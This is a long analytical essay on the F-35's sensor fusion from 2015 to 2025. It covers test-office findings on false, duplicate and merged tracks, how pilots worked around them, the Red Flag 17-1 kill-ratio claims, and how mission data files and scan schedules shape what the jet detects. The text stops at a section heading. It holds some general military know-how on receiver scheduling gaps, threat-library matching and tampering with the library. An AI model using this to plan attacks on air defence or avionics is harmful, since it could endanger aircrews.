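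The controllers did three jobs that the fused picture should have made unnecessary. They checked the coordinates of ground targets. They had to "confirm actual air targets among false tracks", which means that the pilot had more symbols than aircraft and could not sort them out alone. They also watched whether a track was steady, because an unsteady track looked normal to the pilot, who could have fired at it. The jet sends a missile corrections in flight, so a track that jumps or disappears may send the missile to the wrong place.

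The controllers could do all this because they had data from the jet and knew which aircraft were taking part in the test. The office pointed out that a pilot in combat would have no such help.

The programme also changed the test scenarios in ways that made association easier. In some tests it altered the spacing between targets, and in others it limited how hard the targets could turn or what they could do to confuse the sensors. Software that can't separate two aircraft 500 metres apart may manage it at several kilometres, and a target that flies straight stays close to where the software predicted. DOT&E said that Block 2B's performance in combat would depend partly on how far the enemy conformed to these narrow scenarios, "which is unlikely".

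The tests show that, early in 2015, test pilots needed someone else to tell them which symbols to believe. The figure of 11 out of 12 doesn't measure how often false tracks appeared, because some of the help concerned ground coordinates and the office didn't publish how many tests involved each kind of help. There were also only twelve tests, and the programme had chosen them partly to find faults.

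The three postponed tests were all missile shots. The programme completed one in September 2015 with Block 3i and put off the other two until Block 3F because of faults in the radar, fusion and electronic warfare systems.

### What the squadrons received

The programme tried to fix Block 2B's fusion before releasing the software. In March 2015, test pilots made 17 flights in three aircraft using a special build with corrections for fusion faults, both within one aircraft and between aircraft in a formation. The special build performed somewhat better but still had trouble telling ground targets from clutter. The programme then dropped it, released the previous version and left the corrections to Blocks 3i and 3F. Further work on Block 2B would have tied up test aircraft and laboratories needed for the later software.

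The Marine Corps accepted this version and declared its F-35Bs ready for combat at the end of July 2015. Both services knew about many of the same faults, but the Air Force was less willing to ask its pilots to work around them. It named five faults that the programme had to fix before the Air Force would use Block 3i in its first combat-ready jets, and later added two more. The original five concerned the information that pilots saw about weapon targeting, radar tracking, the fused picture, and the health of the radar and main processors. The Marines had not demanded these repairs in Block 2B.

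DOT&E described the result for Block 2B as "ambiguous threat displays, limited ability to respond to threats". A symbol on an ambiguous display may stand for something real, but the pilot can't tell exactly what or where it is. Suppose the screen shows a missile site that could be either of two types, one with a range of 40 km and the other 100 km. A pilot who assumes the shorter range may fly into danger, while one who assumes the longer range may give up a safe route to the target. Switching to another sensor doesn't necessarily help, because the software may have combined the evidence correctly and still not have enough. Faults in electronic warfare contributed to the ambiguity, and the mission data files were late.

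The office concluded that Block 2B jets in combat would need help from command and control crews to avoid threats, find targets and manage their few weapons. Fusion was meant to improve on a similar arrangement, in which a controller describes the battle by radio and the pilot tries to match the description to the screen.

Very few people outside the test force had examined how ordinary pilots coped with this picture. The programme had planned an operational evaluation of Block 2B for 2015 but cancelled it in April 2014 on the advice of the test office, which argued that the modified aircraft would not be ready until mid-2016 and that the evaluation would delay Block 3F. Cancelling it was a sensible way to save time, but it meant that the Marines declared the jet ready without service crews having fully tested the fused picture in combat-like conditions.

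The simulator intended to fill part of the gap was not good enough. By late 2015 the contractor had collected less than 10 percent of the flight data planned for checking it, and most comparisons with the real aircraft showed significant differences. Its models of the sensors and fusion were often unstable. Marine pilots used the simulator that October to rehearse missions, but the operational test team could not use it to draw conclusions about how the F-35 performed.

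Block 3i then moved the Block 2B software onto new processors, and the radar became less dependable. In nearly 200 hours of flight with the last Block 2B test version, the radar failed or developed a fault about once every 32.5 hours. In 215 hours with a 2015 version of Block 3i, this happened once every 4.3 hours. If the faults came at a constant rate, a pilot on a two-hour flight would have had about a 6 percent chance of a radar fault with Block 2B and a 37 percent chance with Block 3i. For four jets flying together, the chance of a fault in at least one radar would have risen from 22 to 84 percent.

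Some of these faults needed the pilot to reset the radar, while others cleared themselves after affecting performance for a while. In both cases the software had to maintain its tracks with less information, so a vague or missing track might be due to the radar rather than the target. In the spring of 2016 the programme stopped testing Block 3F, went back to Block 3i and released a more stable version, roughly matching the final Block 2B software.

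### One aircraft, several symbols

In April 2016 Michael Gilmore, the director of the test office, told the Senate that the F-35 detected and fused signals poorly when there were many of them, and that the problem worsened when several F-35s flew together. The programme had built MADL and fusion to work in crowded skies and in formations of four.

DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* for fiscal 2016 reported that when all the sensors contributed, the software often split one aircraft's track or created extra tracks for it, so the pilot saw several symbols for a single target. One active radar on the ground could also produce several symbols. Sharing tracks over MADL multiplied the errors.

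Signals from ground radars are especially likely to produce false tracks in hilly country. An F-35's antennas may receive a radar's pulses directly and also from a different direction, reflected off a mountainside. A second F-35, 20 km away, receives reflections from other slopes. If the software mistakes a reflection for a new radar, it places a symbol where there is no radar. When dozens of radars are transmitting at once, the software also has to work out which pulses belong together before it can decide where any of them came from.

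Lemons and colleagues, the Lockheed Martin engineers, traced the difficulty to the amount of data that each F-35 receives over MADL. More data improves the accuracy of each track, but each outside report also requires a decision about which track, if any, it belongs to, and any of these decisions can be wrong.

Suppose a jet's three companions each report the same ten aircraft, so its software has to match 30 reports to its own tracks. With the 99 percent test from the textbook example, it wrongly rejects 1 percent of true matches. The chance that it gets all 30 right is 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent. New rounds of reports arrive soon after one another, and about one in four contains at least one mistake. With 30 aircraft, each round requires 90 decisions and the chance of a mistake rises to 60 percent.

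The example makes the software look worse than it would be, because a good design doesn't draw a new symbol after a single rejected report. It can wait for more reports, or merge two tracks that move together. But the example also assumes that each jet's estimate of its own errors is exact. An unnoticed misalignment affects every round, so waiting doesn't remove it.

False tracks spread more simply. If each of four jets creates two false tracks and shares them, every pilot in the formation could see eight. This could happen even if each jet followed the rule against sharing second-hand data and sent only its own observations, because the rule doesn't filter out bad observations.

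### Switching sensors off and asking on the radio

During early development testing, pilots worked around these errors by turning off some of the sensors so that the extra tracks did not form. They also asked other pilots by radio which targets were real. Both methods were reasonable, and they show that the pilots didn't simply believe the screen. But with each one, pilots lost some of what fusion was supposed to provide.

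If the pilot stops using the infrared sensor to track the textbook aircraft at 60 km, the duplicate may disappear, because only the disagreement between the infrared sensor and the radar caused it. The remaining track then relies on the radar, and its sideways error grows from about 52 m to 524 m. If the pilot turns off the radar instead, the direction stays accurate but the jet loses its own measurement of range. Either way, the picture becomes less cluttered but less precise, at a time when the clutter may be a sign of a nearby target worth shooting at.

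The wrong symbol can also vanish. As with the single-sensor check, the pilot can't tell from its disappearance whether it was a false track or a stealthy aircraft that only the infrared sensor could detect.

Finding the source of the trouble also takes time. The fused picture draws on five onboard systems and two datalinks. If a pilot needed five seconds to exclude each source and look at the result, checking all seven would take 35 seconds. In that time, two fighters flying towards each other at 300 metres a second each would close by 21 km. Each exclusion affects the whole picture, so the pilot could lose a good track to the south while investigating a bad one to the north. Excluding the infrared cameras might also mean losing some missile warnings.

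Radio calls keep all the sensors working, but they take time on a channel that the whole formation shares. A pilot has to describe one symbol among many, wait for a wingman to find it and then understand the answer. An enemy may also be able to detect the transmission. Scott McLaren complained that in the F-16, every question on the radio disturbs a pilot's mental picture. He was explaining why the F-35 was better, but his complaint applies here too.

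A wingman's confirmation is independent evidence only if his own radar or another of his own sensors has detected the object. If a false track started in one jet and reached another over MADL, both pilots see the same mistake on their screens. Pilots who forget this could talk each other into attacking empty sky, with more confidence than either would have had alone.

DOT&E said that turning sensors off was unacceptable in combat and contrary to the basic principle of fusion. In practice, pilots were again deciding which contacts on different sensors were the same aircraft. In some ways this was harder than in an older jet such as the F-16, where pilots knew that combining the sensors was part of the job. F-35 pilots had to take apart a picture the software had already combined, and they had trained on the assumption that this would rarely be necessary.

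Pilots could also check a nearby symbol by looking through the helmet, but this was unreliable in the early years. Symbols in the second version of the helmet shook. Its infrared images lagged behind the pilot's head movements, and the services restricted their use. DOT&E reported that test pilots found less shaking, less delay and proper alignment in the third version, which began development flights in December 2014. The symbols still shook during hard turns, when a pilot in a close fight would most want to check them.

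Practising these judgements was difficult too. The F-35 can show pilots simulated threats during a real training flight. To keep simulated data out of the real picture, the contractor wrote a separate program that imitates how fusion would process it. According to DOT&E, this imitation was so inaccurate in 2016 that some functions needed for operational testing might not be usable. Pilots who trained with it might learn to expect duplicates where the real software doesn't produce them, or to trust a kind of track that is often unreliable in flight.

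The pilots in these accounts were mostly test pilots, who usually knew roughly which aircraft were flying, so a second symbol beside a lone target aircraft stood out. A squadron pilot over a defended country would not have that advantage. The workarounds also provide no evidence about merged tracks, which pilots rarely notice.

### Judging the last development builds

The programme released a series of Block 3F builds during 2016, some of them quick fixes for faults that were stopping tests. Lockheed Martin says the last development builds reduced the clutter on pilots' displays. Less clutter doesn't show that the picture became more accurate, because engineers can also reduce it by making the software slower to draw symbols or more likely to merge them. Lemons and colleagues published no before-and-after figures for false, duplicate or wrongly merged tracks.

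Three groups assessed the software in 2016, and DOT&E summarised their findings. In July the Air Force reported "unacceptable problems in fusion and electronic warfare" after a limited series of missions with six Block 3i jets. In August an operational test pilot from Edwards Air Force Base presented an assessment of an early 2016 build of Block 3F, in which all the planned combat missions were rated red and the weak points included fusion, identification, the infrared cameras and the datalinks. In November the joint operational test team predicted severe or substantial problems in every planned mission except reconnaissance.

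The three bad results are weaker evidence than they look because they overlap. The August and November assessments were both based on observing the same development test programme, with different builds. The groups also used different scoring criteria, as DOT&E acknowledged. The Air Force's assessment is the most useful for judging fusion because its crews flew missions with released software. The Air Force still declared its first F-35As ready for combat in August, a month after its own report.

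By the end of October 2016 the Air Force reported that the improved Block 3i software had corrected five of the seven faults it had insisted be fixed. The programme had partly corrected a sixth, which needed the full set of Block 3F functions, and the seventh was waiting for new ground equipment. This was a good result, because the list had included radar tracking and the fused picture.

In the autumn of 2016, the services, test teams and pilots reviewed about 1,200 open deficiency reports for Block 3F. They gave 72 the highest priority, meaning that the services would not field the aircraft unless the programme fixed them. Another 204 could cause a mission to fail in combination with other deficiencies. The next build, which began flight tests in December, contained attempted fixes for fewer than half of these 276.

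The test office's various totals don't make a trend, because each one counted something different:

| When | What the number covers | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Block 2B faults rated "mission critical", with no acceptable workaround | 151 |
| October 2015 | Serious unresolved faults in the full Block 2B aircraft | 91 |
| Late 2015 | Serious unresolved faults in the full Block 3F aircraft | 337 |
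| Autumn 2016 | Faults that the services called critical to correct in Block 3F | 276 |

The fault totals also cover much more than fusion. Of the 337 faults in late 2015, 200 belonged to the mission systems engineers, who were responsible for the sensors, displays, datalinks and fusion together. A total can fall because engineers fixed a fault, a review changed its rating or the programme moved it to the next block. DOT&E noted, for example, that testing was generating fewer extra test points late in 2014 as the programme deferred fixes.

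### The programme's reply

The programme office responded to these reports that it already knew about the problems and was still developing the aircraft. Much of this is fair. Test pilots fly unfinished software to find faults, and finding none would probably mean the testing wasn't thorough enough. The five corrected Air Force items show that engineers acted on what the tests found. The programme office didn't deny the errors, so it and the test office largely agreed about what pilots were seeing.

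The reply works less well for Block 2B. It was unfinished in that Block 3F was still to come, but the Marines declared it ready for war. A pilot sent to fight in August 2015 would have had the ambiguous threat displays and no control room. Knowledge of the faults would have helped mainly if someone had passed it on to the pilot and taught a way to cope.

Critics of the test office object that it holds unfinished software to combat standards, and that its annual reports are out of date by the time people read them. These objections have some merit. The office described how Block 2B jets would fare in a contested war, although commanders had other aircraft to send with them. It also listed many different kinds of faults in one document, which newspapers could easily reduce to a single alarming number.

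But its forecasting method held up fairly well. At the end of 2015, the office calculated from the actual pace of testing that development flights would probably not finish before January 2018. A year later it estimated July 2018 for the mission systems, when the programme office had until recently been forecasting October 2017. Development flight testing ended in April 2018, three months before the office's second estimate and six months after the programme office's. This counts against the charge that the office habitually exaggerated, though it doesn't prove that the office judged the fused picture correctly.

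The unclassified reports rarely give details of how often an error occurred, how many pilots saw it or how much it affected the mission. "Often" could mean one flight in three or one target in three. The reports are good evidence that pilots saw false and duplicate tracks in each of these years, but they contain very little evidence about the rate, which pilots would need to know to judge how much checking was sensible.

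### What was still open in 2018

The programme finished development with more of the fusion work done than in 2015, but it didn't fix every known fault. In September 2018 roughly 900 faults of all kinds remained open across the aircraft, and formal operational testing began that December. The public total doesn't separate errors in the fused picture from problems such as broken fasteners or awkward maintenance software.

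The processors also limited how much more the engineers could add. DOT&E had already warned in 2016 that they were short of memory and computing power when running all of Block 3F, which made the avionics less stable and restricted some functions. The programme planned to put the first new Block 4 functions on the same processors. Better association also needs computing power, because the software has to compare more reports and keep more possible explanations open for longer. That year, DOT&E also complained that the Block 4 plan had neither the money nor the time for an intermediate release to fix the problems left over from Block 3F first.

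## 2016 onwards: how fleet pilots use and rely on the fused picture

The programme office began to field Block 3F in the F-35A in February 2018, and squadron pilots soon had a cleaner fused picture. Two reports by John Venable, a former F-16 pilot who worked for the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, draw on interviews with pilots before and after that change. *Operational Assessment of the F-35A Argues for Full Program Procurement* (Venable, 2016) uses interviews with 31 experienced F-35A pilots. *The F-35A Fighter Is the Most Dominant and Lethal Multi-Role Weapons System* (Venable, 2019) uses interviews with 30 more at Hill Air Force Base in Utah, home of the first operational F-35A wing. Both reports urge the government to buy more of the jets.

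In 2016 all but three of the 31 pilots mentioned "ghosts", by which they meant duplicate tracks, not the false crossing points that engineers call ghosts in triangulation. All 31 were still confident in the improvements they had seen, but their confidence rested partly on an optimistic belief that good fusion was only months away. In its own assessment that July, the Air Force called the fusion problems unacceptable, and the software that mostly fixed them took another year and a half to arrive.

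By 2019 the Hill pilots agreed that ghosts had almost disappeared, and all said they would take the jet into the most dangerous airspace. Venable now wrote that every pilot in 2016 had complained of ghosts, which slightly exaggerates his earlier count and makes the improvement look a little larger.

Although all 30 pilots agreed, a minority of F-35 pilots could still distrust the jet. If one in ten did, a random group of 30 would contain no doubters about 4 percent of the time, and if one in twenty did, about 21 percent of the time. These pilots weren't a random group either, because the Air Force had hand-picked them for its first wing. But they complained freely to Venable about the helmet, the simulators and the maintenance software, and he quoted them without names. They could have complained about fusion too, so their praise is stronger evidence than praise on the manufacturer's website.

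### When the duplicates come back

The Hill pilots said one threat could still appear as two symbols after the pilot turned away from it. The radar is the jet's most accurate sensor, and while it points at a target the software centres the track on the radar's measurement. After the pilot turns away, the track depends on the jet's other sensors and on outside reports, including those from satellites and U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. Each source places the target slightly differently, which can produce the second symbol. The symbols merge when the radar on that jet, or on another F-35 in the network, finds the target again.

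A pair of symbols behind the jet deserves more doubt than a pair in front, which is a more useful rule for pilots than general advice to be sceptical. A pilot can check the symbols by turning round and pointing the radar at them, but one who was leaving the fight would then be flying towards the enemy. A formation can avoid this by keeping one jet pointed at the threat while the others turn away.

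Pointing the radar at a doubtful track lets a pilot check the fused picture against a single sensor. Venable does not report how often pilots went further and displayed only the radar's tracks, or whether any still switched off sensors as the test pilots had done.

Pilots in older fighters also relied on their wingmen to spot threats, and from Vietnam onwards they flew side by side so that each could search the blind area behind the other. The F-35 pilots have given this up. One wingman told Venable that he loses sight of the rest of his formation as they head towards the threat and doesn't see them again until they join up to check for battle damage. The pilots believe that few if any enemy aircraft could get behind them without the sensors giving plenty of warning.

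The pilots have arranged their formations around the fused picture, which is better evidence that they rely on it than anything they said about confidence. They fly farther apart because wider formations make triangulation more accurate, but if the software misses an attacker behind one jet, no wingman is close enough to see it.

Eyesight was even less help at night. Most of the experienced pilots at Hill complained about the helmet's night images. A former A-10 instructor with several hundred hours in the F-35 said he had several times had double vision so bad that he had to close one eye to land safely. A pilot with that problem would struggle to judge whether two symbols belong to one aircraft.

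Pilots also depend on some information that no sensor measures directly. The display draws a ring around each enemy radar, missile site or fighter to show where it could detect and attack the F-35. The software calculates the ring from a library of what each threat can do and from how visible the F-35 is at its current angle, so the ring grows and shrinks as the jet turns. Venable writes that near dense defences there is little margin between killing a missile site and coming within its reach. If the library is wrong, two F-35s that share it would draw the same wrong ring, so asking a wingman would not expose the mistake.

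### Easier to fly, more to manage

Serving pilots mostly describe the benefit of fusion as knowing more. *F-35A proving its worth at Red Flag combat exercise*, an Air Force press release by Garbarino, reports the account of Lieutenant Colonel George Watkins, who commanded the 34th Fighter Squadron at Red Flag 17-1. He said that four of his pilots, who had flown F-15s and F-16s at Red Flag for years, came back amazed that they knew who was who, who was under threat and where to go next. In Endsley's terms, most of this belongs to the second and third levels of situation awareness, which pilots had struggled to reach while busy with the first. But this is testimony about feeling well informed, and a pilot looking at a convincing false track would feel the same way until something contradicted it.

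Lieutenant Colonel Yosef Morris, who commanded another Hill squadron, had two responsibilities as a new F-16 wingman. He had to keep his flight lead in sight and match the green blips on a small screen with what someone was telling him on the radio. In Hill Air Force Base's *'Trial by Flag' for new F-35A pilots*, he says that his own young wingmen interpret and share what the jets gather, and face far greater demands than he did. On his account, one kind of work with information has replaced another, which fits the description "information manager" at least as well as "tactician".

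Lockheed Martin's own pilots, who have the most reason to stress how easy the job has become, say that fusion reduces workload. Scott McLaren claimed the largest saving, in an illustrative ten-minute example he gave Laird. But Tony Wilson, who calls F-35 pilots "true tacticians", also told The National Interest that the designers kept the flying simple because the pilot has so much else to manage. His colleague Monessa Balzhiser, a production and training pilot, said that success comes to depend on how well a pilot can process a lot of constantly changing data.

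Balzhiser also said that pilots can choose what the display shows, including friendly aircraft, ground threats and navigation points, and remove the rest. To decide what to hide, they have to judge what will matter. A pilot might hide the ground threats to concentrate on two fighters, and the fight might then drift 30 km towards a missile site. Even if the software has tracked the site perfectly, the pilot has to remember to bring it back onto the screen unless a separate warning appears. Duplicates make this worse because a cluttered screen gives pilots more reason to hide things.

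*Outsight In*, a page on Lockheed Martin's website, collects praise from serving officers. Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded the wing at Hill, said it was impressive when allied F-35s exchanged data and their pilots saw the same things. He was speaking of occasions "when we can successfully integrate" with other countries' jets, and did not say how often integration failed.

Two sources from Norway, an F-35 partner, also discuss people outside the cockpit. In Defense.info's *Major Morten Hanche*, the Norwegian F-35 pilot spoke about working with the navy and ground-based missile batteries so that many sensors could serve many shooters. Bjerke (2020), a Norwegian master's thesis on command and control with the F-35, considers how much a commander should leave to the pilot. It finds that a centralised network is less flexible than a decentralised one and carries a greater risk of poor situation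 awareness. It recommends rules for delegation that consider both the need for control and trust in the F-35 and its pilot. If commanders follow that advice, more decisions will depend on a picture they cannot check themselves. Neither source shows how often pilots check a track or how hard they work.

### Red Flag 17-1 and the 20 to 1 ratio

At Red Flag 17-1, held at Nellis Air Force Base from 23 January to 10 February 2017, thirteen F-35As from Hill Air Force Base joined F-22s, F-15s, F-16s, B-1 bombers and British Typhoons against a simulated enemy. By 3 February, pilots from the Hill wings were claiming 15 simulated kills for each F-35 lost, according to The Aviationist's *F-35’s kill ratio with Aggressors stands at 15:1 during Red Flag 17-1* (2017). The National Interest's *F-35 Dead* attributes the figure to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

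General Jerry Harris, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for plans, gave the higher ratio in testimony to a House subcommittee on 16 February. He said that fighter pilots tend to exaggerate, but that the reported 15 to 1 was too low: "Looking at the numbers, it was 20 to 1." The transcript, House Armed Services Committee's *Military Services Fifth-Generation Tactical Aircraft Challenges* (2017), shows that he gave no totals for kills or losses when he gave that figure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35As Score High Marks in First Red Flag* (2017) reported only that the ratio was better than 15 to 1.

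Without the totals, the difference between the two ratios means little. Watkins acknowledged a few losses. If the F-35s had 60 kills and three losses, the ratio would be 20 to 1, and counting one disputed shot as a fourth loss would make it 15 to 1.

Missile shots in an exercise are simulated, so someone has to decide whether each one would have hit. That decision depends on assumptions about the missile's range, the target's jamming and how hard the target turned. Lieutenant Colonel Tyler Lewis, who led an adversary squadron at Nellis, told Breaking Defense that he often had no idea he was about to die until he was declared dead. The officers who quoted the kill ratio did not explain the assumptions behind it. Despite its headline, The Aviationist's *Red Flag confirmed F-35 dominance with a 20:1 kill ratio* (2017) noted that the rules of engagement were unknown and advised readers to treat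 the figure with caution.

It is also unclear whose kills the ratio included. The War Zone's *Let's Talk About Those F-35 Kill Ratio Reports From Red Flag* asked whether the F-35s had shot down all of these aircraft themselves or had only been present while others did. The question is fair because the Air Force's own press release said that F-22s were dominating the air threats while the F-35s attacked ground defences. F-15s with modern radars, electronic attack aircraft and radar planes were on the same side, all sharing data. The War Zone also pointed out that nobody had published the ratios for the F-22s or Typhoons, so there was nothing to compare the F-35's figure with.

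The opposing force was large but not especially modern. Aviation Photo Digest's *Red Flag 17-1* counted 22 to 24 enemy aircraft in a mission, a mixture of F-16s, F-15s and A-4 Skyhawks that civilian contractors flew. Watkins said that planners had increased the number and skill of the opponents, and that he had never faced so many advanced threats at Red Flag. But according to The War Zone, the Nellis squadron that regularly plays the enemy used the Air Force's least capable F-16s. These had fairly old radars and relied on ground controllers to direct them to their targets. They also had no infrared search system, so the exercise did not include the main airborne sensor that might find a stealthy F-35.

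Breaking Defense credited kills like these to the F-35's stealth, electronic warfare, cyber capabilities and sensors together. A stealthy jet with separate displays would also have surprised an F-16 that could not see it. To isolate the effect of fusion, the Air Force would have to fly the same jets against the same opponents twice, once with the fused picture and once with pilots combining single-sensor displays by hand. None of the officers who praised the F-35's performance described such a comparison.

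The jets at Red Flag were also flying Block 3i, the interim software. At the same hearing where Harris gave the ratio, General Christopher Bogdan, who ran the F-35 programme, listed "clutter and ghosting" among the Block 3i and 3F faults that had added to the cost of development. So the F-35s achieved their 20 to 1 ratio with a picture that the programme still considered faulty. The pilots may have coped well with the duplicates, or stealth and missiles may have mattered so much that the duplicates hardly affected the result.

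The attacks on ground defences are better evidence of how well the sensors worked, because the pilots had to find the missile sites before they could bomb them. Major James Schmidt said that his formation of four destroyed five surface-to-air threats in 15 minutes without the enemy targeting it once. The F-35s also dropped 27 inert weapons during the exercise and scored 25 direct hits. The hits show that the final coordinates were good, but not how many other symbols the pilots had to rule out first.

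### What new pilots learn instead of radar handling

McLaren told Laird that an F-16 pilot takes around 24 months to go from basic flying skills through formation flying to being comfortable with weapons in different missions. Building the mental models needed to lead two, four or eight aircraft then takes years of practice. He said F-35 training can spend less time on building a picture and more on using one, for example by passing targets to other aircraft or working out how to achieve the effect a commander wants.

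At Hill in 2019 this meant many large missions in which different kinds of aircraft worked together. Planning, flying and debriefing one could take two days. The pilots wanted to keep flying them regularly, but Venable thought they were neglecting simpler practice. They averaged one dogfighting flight in 20, or about six a year, which he considered far too few to master the skill.

Senior officers say that new F-35 pilots become effective very quickly. General Jon Davis, the head of Marine Corps aviation, told the House subcommittee about an exercise in which eight aircraft, including four F-35Bs, faced 20. All eight came home, and the F-35s made most of the kills. The pilot who impressed him most in the debrief was a student on his graduation exercise. Davis said that new F-35 pilots were performing like Marines with three or four years' experience. Garbarino's *Hill Airmen, F-35 a lethal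 combo at Red Flag* includes a similar account from 2019, in which a group commander said that a wingman in the group, seven or eight flights out of training, had warned a pilot with 3,000 hours about a threat.

Both officers chose their examples, and Davis was asking Congress for more jets, but the stories are plausible. The experienced pilot needed to know that a threat was there, and the F-35 could show that to a beginner as clearly as to a veteran. The stories don't cover how a beginner behaves when the threat on the screen isn't real.

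Under the Air Force's formal standard, a pilot straight from flight school needs 500 hours in a fighter to count as experienced, while one who has already met the standard in another fighter needs 300. A new F-35A pilot finishes unit training with just over 100 hours, and the average F-35A pilot flew just over 130 hours in 2018. Venable estimates that new pilots need another three and a half years to reach 500 hours, though his own figures give closer to three. New F-16 pilots in Spain in 1987 often flew more than 300 hours a year, and at that rate the last 400 hours would take about 16 months.

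The F-35 pilots were slower by this measure because they flew less, not because the jet was harder to learn. Exercise results measure how well pilots use a good fused picture, whereas flying hours reflect their exposure to bad weather, low fuel and failing equipment, which is closer to the experience they need when the picture is bad.

Flying often also helps pilots check the fused picture. According to Venable, fighter pilots generally find that their skills decline if they fly twice a week or less, hold steady at three flights and improve at four or more. A pilot in good practice can change displays almost without thinking, while one who has to remember how to bring up a single sensor's tracks is probably less likely to do it during a fight.

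### Recognising a wrong picture

The simulators at Hill did little to prepare pilots for errors in the fused picture, because fusion in the simulator always worked. No duplicates appeared when a pilot turned away from a target, four pilots in linked simulators all saw the same picture, and radar maps of the ground were always clear. Instructors could simulate system failures and emergencies, but not the smaller faults that pilots meet in flight. The simulators also lacked Block 3F more than a year after the jets began to receive it, and most of the pilots complained that the threat libraries were so outdated that the training could hurt them in combat.

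Reliance on the fused picture matters most for pilots who never learned to run sensors by hand. Nine of Venable's 30 pilots at Hill were flying their first fighter. By contrast, SLDinfo's *The Plane is a Broker of Information* (2015) quotes a Marine pilot who had come from the F/A-18, where each sensor processed data in its own way and had its own region of uncertainty. Pilots like him had to learn how each sensor went wrong, which F-35 pilots normally don't need to do because the aircraft fuses the data for them.

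The older pilots' experience may help less than it seems, though. A pilot who knows how an F/A-18's radar misplaces a target cannot predict from that when the F-35's software will show one aircraft as two tracks. A pilot who has flown only the F-35 may know better how its software behaves, including the duplicate tracks that return after a turn, and has no old instincts to unlearn. Neither background helps much when the software merges two aircraft into one track.

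Venable's interviews collected opinions and ratings, which cannot measure how well pilots catch mistakes, and he reports the two groups' opinions of fusion together. A simulator trial could compare the groups directly. Instructors would insert a few false, duplicate and merged tracks into normal missions without saying when, and time how long each group took to notice. They would also need to count how often pilots doubted correct tracks, because a pilot who doubts every track will look good at catching errors. Eye-tracking and a workload questionnaire could show how much attention and effort the checking took.

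Training in the air is more realistic, and the F-35A can add up to four simulated aircraft and ten simulated missile systems to a real flight. But most pilots at Hill avoided this feature because the planning software was awkward. The simulated missile sites were also too generic for pilots to practise picking out individual launchers and radars. On real training ranges, the jet identifies the transmitters as imitations and doesn't draw threat rings around them, so pilots get little practice in judging the rings.

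Debriefs are the best opportunity to discover a wrong track. After an embedded training mission, F-35A pilots can replay the tactical part in three dimensions. The original plan was to synchronise replays of the cockpit displays and the aircraft's flight paths with a list of shots. With all of these, pilots can find a wrong track by comparing the symbols on the displays with the aircraft that actually flew. The debrief may be the first time anyone notices a merged track. Pilots can then ask how they responded to the symbol and whether anything on the screen should have made them suspicious.

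After combat, pilots can't check the fused picture against the enemy's flight records, so they may never learn that a track was wrong. A debrief after a training flight can reveal such errors, but at the Air Force Weapons School, where the best instructors train, it often lasts eight hours. Venable wants operational squadrons to cut their debriefs to the essentials so that pilots can fly more often. Pilots would then see more imperfect pictures in the air but have less time afterwards to find out which ones had misled them.

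## 2018–2025: threat libraries, operational testing and combat

People on the ground determine part of what an F-35 pilot sees by writing the jet's mission data file before takeoff. The software uses this threat library to name what the sensors find and to draw threat rings, and the file also governs part of the sensors' search. A wrong name is harder for a pilot to check than a wrong position, because every jet in the formation may carry the same library.

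### What the mission data file controls

The US Reprogramming Laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida writes the files for American F-35s, and a separate laboratory serves the partner nations. Engineers start with what intelligence agencies know about each radar, such as its frequency, pulse length and pulse interval. They turn this into an entry that the jet can compare with the signals it receives.

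The file also contains scan schedules. Gilmore (2016), then director of the Pentagon test office, told the Senate that these schedules control how the radar and electronic warfare receivers share their time, so that the jet detects, locates and correctly identifies threat signals.

The receiver's schedule affects how soon the jet detects a radar, as an invented example shows. Suppose a receiver covers 20 frequency bands and listens to each for a tenth of a second, so it returns to each band every two seconds. An enemy search radar sweeps its beam across the jet for a tenth of a second every five seconds. The chance that the receiver is listening to the radar's band during a given sweep is about 10 percent, so the jet takes about 50 seconds on average to detect the radar. At 250 metres a second, it flies 12.5 km in that time. If the schedule gives this band every fourth look, the chance rises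 to 50 percent and the average wait falls to about ten seconds.

Favouring one band delays the others only slightly, because the receiver still returns to each of them about every 2.5 seconds. But if the engineers favour three bands in this way, the other 17 share a quarter of the time and each gets one look every 6.8 seconds. The receiver would then take nearly three minutes on average to detect a radar in one of those 17 bands, and the jet would fly more than 40 km towards it in that time.

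The engineers who write the schedule are therefore also choosing which radars the jet will probably find late, and the pilot can't see this choice. The fusion software can direct a sensor to fill a gap in an existing track, but a radar that the receiver has never detected has no track, so the screen looks the same as if the radar weren't there.

Engineers face a similar trade-off in identifying radars as in association. Suppose the threat library lists one type of radar as waiting 400 to 500 microseconds between pulses and another as waiting 520 to 600. A signal with an interval of 510 matches neither entry, so the radar goes unidentified. If engineers widen both entries by 20 microseconds at each end, the signal matches both. Real entries use more features, but narrow ones still leave more radars unidentified and wide ones cause more misidentifications. The software attaches a confidence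 to each identification, but the reliability of that confidence depends on the quality of the entries.

### A laboratory short of equipment

Before a file goes to the squadrons, engineers at the laboratory use signal generators to imitate enemy radars and check how well the jet's equipment copes with them. A modern air defence network has many radars transmitting at once, some on similar frequencies, which is harder to handle than one radar at a time. A realistic test therefore needs enough generators to produce all those signals together.

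Gilmore told the Senate that the laboratory could not do this for Block 3F. The programme office had received $45 million for the work in fiscal 2013 but had not ordered the equipment in time. Some complex items would take at least two years to arrive, and he estimated the laboratory would be ready in late 2019 at the earliest. He said US F-35s would be at substantial risk of failure if they had to fight modern threats before then. The partner nations' laboratory was going to be better equipped than the American one.

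By late 2019 the programme had added generator channels and improved the programming tools, but DOT&E reported for fiscal 2019 that the laboratory "still lacks adequate equipment" to test and optimise the files fully under realistic, stressing conditions. The programme had budgeted for some of the missing hardware and software, which DOT&E said were already late for the jets in service and for Block 4.

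This is some of the test office's firmest evidence, because anyone with access can count signal generators, while judging a fused picture takes interpretation. The Air Force and Navy were sending pilots up with libraries that nobody had fully checked against the threats the jet was built to face. That doesn't prove the files were wrong, since an engineer can write a correct entry without a realistic test, and the unclassified reports give no rate for wrong or missing names.

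Updates can also be slow. In 2019 the programme planned to deliver new software every six months, with mission data and other support products ready within six months of the end of testing. DOT&E expected mission data to take longer. The programme was supporting six versions of the software on about 430 jets, and each version needs compatible mission data.

Those times are for a package that goes with new software. Engineers could probably add one signature to a working file much faster. They would need a good recording of the signal, and would then have to check that the new entry didn't also match signals from another radar. They would still have to make that check with a trained model that they could retrain between flights.

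The laboratory is also a target, because someone who could alter the library might make a missile site appear under a harmless name on every jet that loaded the file. According to DOT&E's report for fiscal 2024, testers began looking for the laboratory's weaknesses and staging mock attacks on it, and this work was to continue into 2025.

### The SA-20 near Ukraine

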